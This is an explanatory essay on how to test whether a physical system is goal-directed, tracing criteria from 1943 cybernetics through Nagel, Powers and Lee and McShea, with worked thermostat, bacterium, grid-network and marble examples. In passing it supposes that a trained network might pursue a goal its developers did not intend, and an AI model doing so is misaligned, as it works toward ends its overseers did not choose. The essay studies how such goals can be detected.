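# How to Tell Whether a Physical System Is Goal-Directed: Criteria from Cybernetics to Neural Networks

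## The question, four test cases and what to fix before judging

A goal-directed system is organized to bring about or maintain some outcome. A falcon seems to qualify because it changes course when its prey does. Heat-seeking missiles also seem to qualify, as do kidneys, which keep the water content of the blood steady. But all of these are made of parts that obey ordinary physical laws, and so is a marble in a bowl, which also ends up in one particular place wherever it starts. Since 1943, engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed tests for goal-directedness, but the tests give conflicting results for some very simple objects.

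Whether a system has a goal is a question about how its behaviour depends on circumstances. To test for a goal, we choose an outcome, make a change that would ordinarily prevent it, and see whether the system adjusts its behaviour so that the outcome still occurs. What the system is for, what it feels, and what its maker intended are separate questions, though they are easily confused with this one.

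### Goals, functions and intentions

An object can have a function without having a goal, and this distinction causes the most confusion. Tugby's short book *Teleology* defends the view that a thing has a function when it contributes to a goal of some system. For example, the bimetallic strip in a thermostat (two bonded metals that bend as they warm) has the function of gauging temperature. Coat pegs and fridge magnets have functions because people use them, but neither is complex enough to pursue a goal.

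Whether a system is goal-directed also doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) started from voluntary action, but they defined purpose by behaviour alone. Their example was a person who decides to drink and so selects an outcome, the glass at the lips, rather than a sequence of muscle contractions. Under their definition, an active object behaves purposefully if an observer may interpret what it does as directed to a final condition, in which it stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, but a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets the definition whether or not it has any experience.

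They also separated the machine's goal from its maker's. A clock's designer has a purpose, but its hands move towards no particular final condition, and a gun can fire at random as easily as at a target. Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could be organized in a way that kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses that example to argue that intentions are not sufficient to fix a machine's goal. He adds that they are arguably not necessary either, since a system that came together by accident could behave in the same way. Another reason to keep designers out of the definition is that an intention already involves a goal, so explaining the missile's goal by the engineer's intention leaves goals in general unexplained.

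The view behind these arguments is called the system-property theory, a label from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. It holds that whether a system is goal-directed depends only on how the system is organized and behaves now, although natural selection or a designer may explain how it came to exist. Tugby sets out the theory in terms of two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It has persistence if it compensates for disturbances and so stays on a path towards the outcome. A disturbance is a change inside or outside the system that would prevent the outcome if the system did nothing.

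Nagel made this more formal. He describes a system by the states of the parts that matter to the outcome. Suppose the outcome holds now, but altering any one part and leaving the rest as they are would end it. The system is directively organized if the other parts then change so that the outcome holds later, or is at least returning. The wider the range of alterations the system can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is, so goal-directedness comes in degrees. The definitions all avoid the word "goal", as intended, and an experimenter can often apply them without opening the system up. Two difficulties remain. The definitions may also count the marble as goal-directed, and it is unclear what they imply for a system that never reaches its goal.

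The 1943 paper came out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that used tracking data to extrapolate where a plane would be when a shell arrived. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, developed around such devices. In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers of biology adopted cybernetic ideas, hoping to explain purposive language about organisms without appealing to minds or vital forces. From the 1970s they turned mostly to the narrower notion of function, which many of them now ground in natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), explicitly cybernetic accounts have since fallen out of favour, though its 2026 revision notes a revival of related accounts based on self-maintaining organization.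 AI researchers already had methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour when they began to worry that a trained system might pursue goals its developers did not intend.

### Four cases

A room thermostat is the standard example. Suppose its strip closes an electrical contact when it cools to 19.5 °C, which starts the boiler, and opens the contact at 20.5 °C, which stops it. Suppose also that the house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside, and that the boiler delivers 6,000 watts from oil in its own tank. At 5 °C outdoors, holding 20 °C takes 15 × 200 = 3,000 watts, so the boiler runs about half the time.

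The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight runs broken by tumbles, which leave it pointing in a new direction. In a uniform liquid the runs last about 1 second on average and the tumbles 0.1 second, according to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*, and the cell follows a random walk. When the cell's motors turn counterclockwise, they wind its flagella into a bundle that pushes it forward, and when one or more turn clockwise the cell tumbles, as *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* explains. In a food gradient the cell compares the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides* describes how more food makes the cell's receptors less active, which lowers the level of a signalling protein (the phosphorylated form of CheY) that triggers tumbling.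 Runs up the gradient therefore last longer, so the cell climbs it without steering towards the food. If upward runs averaged 1.5 seconds and downward runs 1 second, then a hundred runs, half in each direction, would give 75 seconds of swimming up and 50 down.

Another test case is a neural network trained to navigate a grid. A neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a situation. Layers of simple units multiply these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights and combine the results to produce output numbers, which here represent a move up, down, left or right. During training, a program runs the network on many grids, scores it for reaching a marked square, and automatically makes small changes to the weights to improve the score.

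A policy describes what the trained network does by giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, from a particular square the network might move up with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the system is supposed to favour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse on a grid that scores +1 for reaching a piece of cheese and −1 for missing it. Only the comparison between outcomes matters, so +2 and −2 would describe the same mouse. The utility function is a hypothesis about why the system follows its policy, and much of the later argument is about how well the policy supports that hypothesis.

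Two networks with the same policy may work differently inside. An open 7-by-7 grid has 2,352 combinations of current square and goal square (49 × 48), and one network could in effect store the right move for each. Another could compare possible routes and choose the shortest. The second network would be using learned optimization, a process inside a trained network that searches among options and selects them by an objective, and that was acquired in training rather than written by a programmer. Researchers dispute how much searching a process must do to count. Training is also an optimization process, but it happens outside the network and stops once the network is trained.

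Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, text pictures of grids 7 to 15 squares across, with varying amounts of wall, and prompted it to move to the goal one step at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But this is a general-purpose model following instructions, and nobody had trained it specially for grids, so we should be somewhat cautious about applying the results to a network trained for the task.

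The marble in a bowl is the control. It rolls back to the bottom after any push that doesn't carry it over the rim. Hardly anyone would say it has a goal, so a test that gives the marble its highest score probably measures something other than goal-directedness.

### Five choices to make in advance

Before running a test, the observer must decide what to test and against what. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. The paper argues that each of these four properties depends on some prior commitment by the observer. For testing goal-directedness, it helps to divide the commitments slightly differently, into the system's boundary, the candidate goal, the range of disturbances, the time span and the comparison case.

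It can be hard to decide where a system ends and its surroundings begin. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network could include all the layers and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. This choice can change, among other things, the best available policy.

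The tester needs to name the candidate goal, the outcome the system might be directed at, before running the test. Otherwise any behaviour passes, because a goal can be chosen afterwards to fit it. One can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill or, as Abel and colleagues suggest, of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

Disturbances need a stated range because every system fails under some disturbance. With its windows shut, the example house can stay at 20 °C until the temperature outdoors drops to −10 °C. The boiler is then running at full power, and the room cools if it gets any colder outside. The kind of disturbance matters as well as the size. *The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, gives the example of a self-driving car, which can cope with being moved to another spot on the road but probably not with changes to the memory that holds its program. The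 marble recovers from a change of position or speed but not from being reshaped into a cube, because it then no longer rolls. We also need to say what counts as a response. The thermostat always follows the same rule, turning the boiler on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C, so its behaviour is adaptive only if a change of output is enough, without a change in the rule.

The time span alone can reverse a verdict. The boiler stays off while the room drifts from 20.5 °C down to 19.5 °C, so an observer who saw only that stretch would see a room getting colder and no response. Over a whole winter, the heating also depends on the oil supply. A thousand litres holds roughly 10,000 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 139 days at 3,000 watts, ignoring losses, and after that the heating fails unless someone refills the tank. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological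 organization*, note that a cheetah's goal can equally well be described as catching prey or producing offspring, depending on how far ahead one looks. Arghal and colleagues stopped each attempt at one and a half times the length of the shortest route, mainly to catch cases where the model was moving back and forth.

The last thing to fix is the comparison case, which people often leave out. Suppose a boiler with no thermostat gives off 3,000 watts all day. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the boiler keeps the house at 20 °C, as the thermostat does, so measuring the average room temperature can't distinguish them. At −5 °C outdoors, it lets the house fall to 10 °C. Random behaviour and perfect behaviour are also common comparisons, but they measure different things. A mouse that heads for the cheese eight times out of ten looks purposeful compared with one that chooses by coin flip, and mediocre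 compared with one that never misses. MacDermott and colleagues measure how far behaviour is from chance, while Arghal and colleagues measure how far it is from the best possible policy. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that a system may do badly on their measure because it lacks ability, not because it lacks a goal.

One reasonable way of filling in the list for the four cases is this:

| | Thermostat | *E. coli* | Grid network | Marble |
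|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Switch, boiler, radiators, tank | The cell with its flagella | The network, without the grid | Marble and bowl |
| Candidate goal | Room within half a degree of 20 °C | Higher food concentration | The marked square | The lowest point |
| Disturbances | Open window, colder weather | A turn the wrong way, a shifted food source | A new wall, a different start | A push short of the rim |
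| Time span | Hours | Minutes | 1.5 times the shortest route | Seconds |
| Comparison case | Constant heating | The same cell in a uniform liquid | Random moves | A marble on a level table |

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their argument is informal, as they say themselves, and it shows that a verdict needs a frame without showing that every frame is as good as every other. Once the question is whether a bacterium climbs a gradient, a time span of a thousandth of a second is just a mistake, because a single run takes a thousand times as long. (Whether the dependence makes goals subjective is a further dispute.)

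### Where the thermostat ends

The choice of boundary causes the most trouble when nobody states it, and "thermostat" could refer to at least three systems. The first is the switch alone, meaning the strip and its contacts. On a workbench, it closes when cold and opens when warm, but it heats nothing. If having a goal requires some influence over the outcome, the switch cannot have the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their own measure gives zero in such a case.

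If the same switch is screwed to the wall and wired to the boiler, and we count the boiler as part of its surroundings, its movements affect the room. It could then qualify by that standard. It still would not qualify under the definitions of Rosenblueth and colleagues, because they reserve purposeful behaviour for objects that supply the energy for their own output, and the switch only controls the boiler's 6,000 watts. They class such behaviour as passive and give a soaring bird as an example.

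This objection disappears if we widen the boundary to the whole heating system, including the tank. If someone opens a window, the house loses 350 watts per degree instead of 200, and staying at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors now takes 5,250 watts. The room cools to 19.5 °C, the contact closes, and the boiler has enough spare capacity to bring the temperature back up, so the heating system passes.

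If the boundary also includes the walls and the air, the system is the heated house. The candidate goal is now a state of the system itself, as 37 °C is a state of a human body, and the house passes the window test just as the heating did. Now suppose a lamp under the switch keeps the strip 3 degrees warmer than the room. The contact opens and closes as before, the strip stays near 20 °C, and the house settles at about 17 °C. Someone who drew the boundary around the heating system and named "strip at 20 °C" as the candidate goal would record a success, while someone who chose the house and "house at 20 °C" would record a failure. Moving the boundary tends to change the candidate goal too, so when people disagree about one, it helps to check whether they really disagree about the other.

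*The ground of optimization* avoids the problem by drawing one boundary around both the thing doing the work and the thing being worked on, then asking whether the whole system tends towards a small set of end states. This suits a tree, where nobody can say which part directs the growth of the rest. But when the whole system does tend towards such states, the test doesn't show which part, if any, is responsible.

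### Crediting a part with the goal of the whole

Bourrat and Barron write that treating goal-directedness as a property of a part, when it belongs only to the larger whole, is a form of the metonymic fallacy. The name comes from metonymy, the figure of speech in which "the crown" stands for a government. They are criticizing a recent move in biology to describe cells, tissues and organisms alike as agents with agendas.

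Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment to decide which levels of biological organization are good candidates for having goals. They imagine moving an entity to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could keep itself going and reproduce. A human gene moved to a random spot in the nucleus would generally not be copied, since copying has to begin at particular sites in the DNA. An organ would have to be reconnected to blood vessels and nerves. Both are therefore poor candidates. A free-living bacterium passes easily, as do most whole organisms. Beehives also pass, since beekeepers routinely move them whole. Certain stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome can do so only when other such stretches have supplied the necessary proteins, and Bourrat and Barron accept that these pass in one cell and fail in another.

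Tugby draws the line elsewhere, counting the renal system among the paradigm cases of goal-directedness, and an organ that compensates for disturbances while in place meets the system-property definition. The disagreement is partly about which goals count, because Bourrat and Barron consider only survival and reproduction. They also sensibly confine themselves to biology. Neither a thermostat nor a grid network maintains itself or reproduces, so every machine would fail their test, and the test could not distinguish one machine from another.

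The warning also applies to machines, even if the test does not. If the wiring is reversed, a closed contact stops the boiler and an open one starts it. The switch still bends at the same temperatures, but a room that is slightly too warm now gets heated further, up to 35 °C on a 5 °C day, and a room that is slightly too cool goes down to 5 °C. The goal therefore belonged to the whole arrangement, because if the switch by itself had been directed at 20 °C, changing the wires should not have made it drive the room away from that temperature.

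It is easy to make the same mistake on a larger scale with a trained network. During training, the network and scoring program together push the score upwards, and if someone scrambles a few of the weights halfway through, further training will usually repair the damage. The training set-up therefore shows persistence, with a high score as the candidate goal. But the network is only one part of that set-up, and once it is removed at the end of training with its weights fixed, nothing corrects them. The network may well be directed at the marked square, or at something that happened to coincide with the marked square during training. It has to be tested separately, because the success of the training process doesn't show which.

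## Looking for a feedback loop

In negative feedback, a deviation from a reference value causes a change that reduces the deviation. When a room cools below the set temperature, the thermostat turns on the heating, which warms the room. Rosenblueth and colleagues based their account of purpose on this idea, and reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They thought teleology had been discredited mainly because explaining an action by its goal seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. A thermostat avoids this problem because it responds to the current difference between the room's temperature and the setting.

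### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. The observer records the object's inputs and outputs without examining its internal structure. They then classified behaviour with four questions, asking each one only if the answer to the previous question was "yes".

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active: a torpedo | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
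| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback: a machine steering by the light of a moving target | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate? | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

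Prediction can also be of different orders. The cat predicts only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the stone's path as well. Shooting with a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

The energy question seems to separate systems that belong together. An unpowered glide bomb that steers itself at a ship would apparently count as passive, like the soaring bird, although it follows the ship just as the torpedo does. The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *The Teleological Mechanism*, an online essay that applies the scheme to AI, points out that a plant could be passive because its energy comes from the sun, or active because it runs on stored energy.

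The 1943 paper is not quite consistent about feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then gives examples of purposeful behaviour without it. One is a snake's strike, which is so fast that nerve impulses probably couldn't travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to alter the movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. In the first, a signal from the prey sets off the strike. In the second, which applies only to teleological behaviour, signals keep arriving and modifying the movement. This is probably the intended meaning, but a signal that arrives only before the movement isn't feedback by the paper's own definition.

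A feedback loop can also fail by overcorrecting. Suppose a machine chasing a light corrects its heading in steps. If each correction is half the error, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, 8 degrees becomes 12 on the other side, then 18 back on the first side, then 27, and the machine misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

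### Finding a loop from outside

One way to find a feedback loop without opening the system is to disturb a variable and see whether the system resists the change. William Powers, who began applying control engineering to living things in the 1950s, developed this into a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which variable the system is keeping steady, calculates how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed it, then applies the disturbance and measures how far the variable actually moves. If it moves much less than expected, and the system's own output accounts for the difference, the guess was probably right. If it moves the full distance, the experimenter tries another variable. The disturbance should be gentle, because a strong one may exceed what the system can counteract and make it look as if the system isn't controlling the variable.

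A thermostat shows the arithmetic, though it helps to use a smoother one than the on-off switch described earlier. Suppose the heater gives 9 units of heat for every degree the room is below 20 °C, and the house loses 1 unit for every degree it is warmer than outdoors. The temperature settles where the two are equal. Writing T for the room and D for outdoors:

9 × (20 − T) = T − D, so T = 18 + D/10

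At 10 °C outdoors, the room settles at 19 °C, with 9 units of heat coming in and 9 going out. When the outdoor temperature drops to 0 °C, the room falls to 18 °C and the heater gives 18 units. If the heater were fixed at 9 units, the room would stay 9 degrees above the outdoor temperature, so it would fall from 19 °C to 9 °C. The thermostat therefore reduces the drop in room temperature from 10 degrees to 1.

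So this criterion does yield a measurement. If the heater's response per degree is G times the heat loss per degree, the room's temperature changes 1/(1 + G) as much as it would with fixed heating. Here G is 9, and a G of 99 would cut the fall to a tenth of a degree. The fall never reaches zero, because this heater gives heat only when the room is below the setting. Someone who had never seen the dial could also work out the setting from the same readings. The heater gave 9 units at 19 °C and 18 units at 18 °C, so it would give none at 20 °C, which is the setting.

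The comparison with fixed heating is essential because even that house has some negative feedback. If guests warm it to 22 °C and then leave, the house loses heat faster than the heater supplies it and drifts back to 19 °C. Anything that cools does this, so negative feedback is too easy to find to be a useful test by itself. The test should measure how much feedback the heater's response adds.

Powers's test can also separate variables that usually move together. In the earlier example, a lamp keeps the thermostat's strip 3 degrees warmer than the room, and we can ignore the little heat it gives the room. If it is 10 °C outdoors and the heater's output is held constant, the lamp raises the strip from 19 °C to 22 °C and leaves the room at 19 °C. If the heater responds as usual, the strip rises only to 19.3 °C, while the room falls to 16.3 °C. The system is controlling the temperature of its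 sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two match. Powers held that animals likewise vary what they do to control what they sense.

As a further check, the experimenter can disable the sensor. If some other device holds the strip at 19 °C, the heater gives 9 units whatever the weather, and the room falls the full 10 degrees. (A marble in a bowl passes the first part of the test, since a breeze shifts it less than it would shift a marble on a level table. But it has no separate sensor to disable.)

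### Two loops in a bacterium

*E. coli* is harder to fit into this scheme because its chemotaxis (movement along chemical gradients) involves two loops, and only one has an obvious reference value.

The inner loop, which biologists call sensory adaptation, keeps the activity of the cell's receptors steady. Food lowers that activity, which makes the cell tumble less. Without the loop, a cell that swam into a richer region would keep tumbling too rarely and soon lose its ability to respond to further changes. Two enzymes prevent this. One adds methyl groups, small chemical tags that raise the receptors' activity. The other removes the tags, and works faster when the receptors are active. Low activity therefore leads to more tags, which bring the activity back up.

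As an example with invented numbers, suppose receptor activity equals the effect of the tags minus the effect of the food, and the enzymes gradually return it to 1. With food at 2 and tags at 3, the activity is 1. When the cell swims to where food is at 2.5, the activity drops to 0.5, so the current run tends to last longer. Over the following seconds the tags build up to 3.5, the activity returns to 1, and the cell tumbles at its old rate in a richer place. Because the tags lag behind the food, they act as a short memory that lets the cell compare the current food concentration with that of a moment ago. Mutants that lack the first enzyme hardly ever tumble, those that lack the second tumble almost constantly, and neither kind climbs gradients well.

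The outer loop runs through the water. Swimming changes the food concentration around the cell, which changes the receptors' activity and so the time until the next tumble. But it isn't clear what this loop controls. If the cell controlled food concentration as a thermostat controls temperature, then adding sugar everywhere should make it act to lower the concentration. Instead it tumbles less for a while, adapts, and returns to its random walk. It would keep climbing toward higher concentrations until its receptors could no longer detect differences between them.

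A better candidate for the controlled variable is the rate at which conditions improve along the cell's path, though the cell controls it only loosely. In the figures used earlier, downward runs lasted as long as runs in a uniform liquid. A cell turned the wrong way therefore behaves, for that run, much like a cell with no feedback loop, and its progress shows up only as an average over many runs. Rosenblueth and colleagues would presumably have classed the cell with the amoeba, under feedback without prediction, because its memory records where conditions have improved but does not predict where the food will be.

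### Stopped clocks and the Holy Grail

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. He noted that a perfectly still object counts as behaving if the things around it move. The definition of purpose is almost as easy to satisfy, and Nahas describes two of Taylor's examples. A clock would count as purposeful if it happened to break down at midnight on 1 January, and so would a roulette wheel if someone added a weight to it.

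Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. According to Nahas, they accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful, revising their classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour and putting the wheel there along with the compass needle.

That reply is consistent, but it seems to count too many things as purposeful. If a compass needle is purposeful because it settles towards north, it is hard to see why a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl isn't. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* treats such cases as the recurring problem for cybernetic accounts. The stopped clock is less of a problem for the feedback criterion itself. If someone moves its hands, they stay where they are put, so no feedback is holding them at midnight. The broad class of purposeful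 behaviour is vulnerable to Taylor's examples in a way that the narrower, teleological class is not.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also described a car chasing a man with the evident purpose of running him down, an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person drives the car or sensors and mechanical controls do. It makes no difference to a disturbance test, because either car swerves after the man when he dodges. But Taylor connected purpose with desire and belief, and a swerve doesn't show whether the car has any, so the two sides were largely answering different questions on this point.

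Israel Scheffler's objection is harder to meet. Feedback, as the 1943 paper describes it, needs signals from the goal, and sometimes there is no goal for them to come from. Larry Wright's *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism* gives Scheffler's examples, including a man groping in the dark for matches that aren't there and a seeker of the Holy Grail. The difficulty also arises without an explicit plan. A rat keeps pressing a lever after the psychologist has stopped supplying pellets, and a baby cries for a mother who has gone to the shop. A standing train passenger thrusts out a foot to keep balance without receiving any signal from the spot where the foot lands. Nahas traces a similar point to the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who observed in 1918 that a person can hunt for a pin when there is no pin.

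Some of these cases are more damaging than others. The phrase "signals from the goal" was misleading even for thermostats, because the signal comes from the strip and the device compares it with a setting. The passenger can likewise feel the body tilting and act to reduce the tilt, so there is an error to correct without any goal-object. The rat was in a loop, in which pressing brought food and food reduced hunger, until the psychologist broke the loop. The rat then keeps pressing for a time with nothing to guide it. The seeker of the Grail was never in a loop with the Grail, though he can compare each cup he finds with a description in his head.

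Feedback can account for the last case only if we include a reference value and a comparison inside the system, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had deliberately left the system's internals out of their definitions. This fits Wimsatt's view, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, that Taylor's and Scheffler's objections mainly count against treating the system as a black box. The controlled-variable test also misses this case because it works by detecting successful compensation, and there is none when the goal is out of reach.

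### Useful action without feedback

Some systems compensate very well without a feedback loop. Suppose we replace the thermostat with a sensor on the outside wall, and the heater gives 1 unit for every degree the outdoor temperature is below 20 °C. At 10 °C outdoors it gives 10 units, and at 0 °C it gives 20. The room's temperature never affects the heater, yet the room stays at exactly 20 °C both times, which is better than with the thermostat. Engineers call this feedforward control, because the heater acts on the disturbance before it has caused any error.

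This heater has no feedback loop, but it gets a perfect score on the controlled-variable test if the experimenter disturbs only the weather, since the room moves 0 degrees where fixed heating would have let it move 10. Now suppose that an open window doubles the heat loss to 2 units per degree while the temperature outdoors is 10 °C. The feedforward heater still gives 10 units, which now keep the room only 5 degrees above outdoors, at 15 °C. In the house with the thermostat, the room drops from 19 °C to about 18.2 °C. So an experimenter looking for feedback should include a disturbance that the system can sense only through its effect on the outcome.

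Like the feedforward heater, the snake relies on information it gathered beforehand, so a frog that jumps after the strike has begun will probably escape. There may still be a feedback loop over a longer period, since a snake that misses can strike again. But even a single strike is clearly organized to catch the frog, and Rosenblueth and colleagues classed it as purposeful. Negative feedback therefore isn't necessary for goal-directedness, though it helps a system cope with disturbances that neither evolution nor an engineer has provided for individually.

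### Where a neural network's loop runs

In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output and no connection leads back. If the grid network is feedforward, it has no feedback loop on its own. Moving on the grid creates one, because each move changes the network's position and the next input reflects the new position. An experimenter can break this loop by giving the network its starting position as input at every step. Its move probabilities will then stay the same, and it will reach the goal only by luck unless the goal lies straight ahead.

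A recurrent network passes some of its internal activity on to its next step, so its wiring contains a loop, but that loop doesn't have to correct anything. With its input frozen, the network could still count its moves and complete a memorized route. Rosenblueth and colleagues warned that engineers use "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of an apparatus's output returns as input, as in certain amplifiers, and may simply add to the signal. In the narrow sense, which they used, the distance from a goal controls the behaviour. A wiring diagram can show that output returns as input without showing that the distance from a goal controls what the system does.

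Most current language models are feedforward within a single step. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token passes through the layers once. Each token then becomes part of the model's next input. If the model drafts a route, finds that the route crosses a wall and rewrites it, it has corrected the route through a feedback loop in its own text. When the model acts in steps and receives the result of each action, another loop runs through the environment, as it does for the grid network.

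The loop through the environment exists because somebody connected the network's outputs to the grid. An untrained network with random weights would be in the same loop, so the loop isn't evidence of a learned goal. Training produces the network's responses, which determine whether the loop corrects errors or makes them worse. If an experimenter moves the trained network to another square and it still reaches the marked one, we learn that its responses suit the squares along the way. But a network that merely stores the right moves would score the same as one that compares routes.

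Perry had already discussed thermostats in 1917. Nahas reports that he doubted whether their adjustments amounted to purpose, because nothing in them counts as choosing a means to an end. Perry thought such a choice required learning, in which one tendency keeps an animal trying and defines success, and the animal adopts particular actions because they have worked. The network that stores its moves does badly by this standard, because its trial and error took place during training and it has no way to try something else when a move fails.

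The absence of a loop isn't much of a guide either. A programmer can turn any loop that runs a fixed number of times into a feedforward network by copying each round as a further set of layers. If each round halves an estimate's error, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size, with no connection leading back. A feedforward network could in principle carry out a short search in this way, between receiving a picture of the grid and choosing a single move. Nobody would discover that search by looking for a path from the network's outputs back to its inputs.

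## Disturbing the system and measuring whether it recovers

Another approach is to measure the recovery itself, without examining the mechanism. The experimenter knocks the system off course, or starts it somewhere new, and records whether it still heads for the candidate goal. Philosophers have described such tests since the 1940s, and more recently biologists and AI researchers have quantified them. The measurements are useful, but they depend heavily on which disturbances the experimenter tries.

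### Persistence without plasticity, and the reverse

In 1947, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite made plasticity the mark of goal-directed behaviour, and Nagel also required persistence. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) illustrates both with a rat in a maze that has food at the centre. The rat shows plasticity by finding the food from any entrance, and persistence by taking another passage when someone blocks one.

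Both ideas also apply to systems that hold something steady. Bedau gives the example of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90% water. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. The level returns to about 90% from above or below (plasticity), and it returns because the organs adjust to whatever changed it (persistence).

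A system can be persistent without being very plastic, and vice versa. Suppose a warehouse delivery cart follows a line painted on the floor. It is persistent, because it steers back if someone nudges it a few centimetres aside, and if someone stands in its way it waits and then carries on. But it is not very plastic, because it goes nowhere in an aisle with no line. A second cart photographs the warehouse once, plans a route to the loading bay from wherever it happens to be, and then drives that route with its sensors off. This cart is plastic, because it can reach the bay from every aisle, but not very persistent, because a nudge on the way sends it into a shelf.

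The second cart fails because it follows a remembered plan that no longer fits. If a system has no memory and the disturbance only moves it, the two tests are equivalent, because the system behaves from its new position exactly as if it had started there. A feedforward grid network has no memory, so pushing it to another square halfway through a run just repeats a test of plasticity. To learn more, the experimenter has to change something else, such as the walls.

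### Counting moves towards the goal

The biologists Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both properties into numbers. Their persistence measures how much more often a system moves towards the goal than chance would predict. The experimenter divides the system's path into moves, then counts the total, N, and the number that reduce the distance to the goal, G. R is the probability that a randomly moving object in the same place would make such a move. Persistence is then:

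P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

A system that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. On an open line, half of all random moves go the right way, so R is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 2G/N − 1. (Studies of random walks use "persistence" for something else, the tendency to keep going in the same direction. A bacterium swimming straight away from its food has plenty of that kind and none of this one.)

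On a grid, R depends on position. An object in open space that shares neither a row nor a column with the goal has two good moves out of four, so R is 0.5. If it shares a row or column with the goal, only one move in four is good, or one in three if it is also against an edge. In a corner, both available moves may be good. R is then 1 and persistence is undefined, since even a perfect system couldn't do better than chance.

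R can also allow for outside forces. Suppose a slow current carries bacteria towards sugar, so that even cells that can't sense it make 60 good moves in every 100. If normal cells make 62, their persistence is (0.62 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.05. An experimenter who wrongly assumed the water was still would get 0.24.

Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how much a more distant start lengthens the path. The experimenter plots path length against starting distance, using the median path at each distance, and fits a straight line. If S is the slope of the line, plasticity is:

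Q = 1/S

A system that always takes the direct route has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds four metres of path, plasticity is 0.25. Plasticity compares the system with a perfect one, not a random one. A random walk on an unbounded line or plane eventually reaches the goal from anywhere, so recording only whether the system arrives would not be useful. The random walk's path lengths also vary too much to give a stable slope.

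Scores on the two measures can differ widely. Suppose one walker zigzags, so that every one-metre step brings her 10 centimetres nearer the goal. Her persistence is 1 and her plasticity is 0.1. A second walker makes 98 random one-centimetre shuffles, half of them in the right direction, and two straight dashes of 10 metres each towards the goal. She makes 51 moves towards the goal and 49 away from it, so her persistence is 0.02, but she gets 20 metres nearer by walking about 21 metres, so her plasticity is 0.95. Lee and McShea describe a similar pair without the numbers.

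Their persistence differs slightly from the property Nagel described, because measuring it involves no deliberate disturbance. They argue that the kind of disturbance doesn't matter, since any disturbance leaves the system somewhere, and persistence is its tendency to head for the goal from there. This argument seems to work for a bacterium, whose own tumbles turn it off course every second or so. It works less well for the cart that drives with its sensors off, which would score close to 1 as long as nobody touched it.

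### A bacterium and a fingertip

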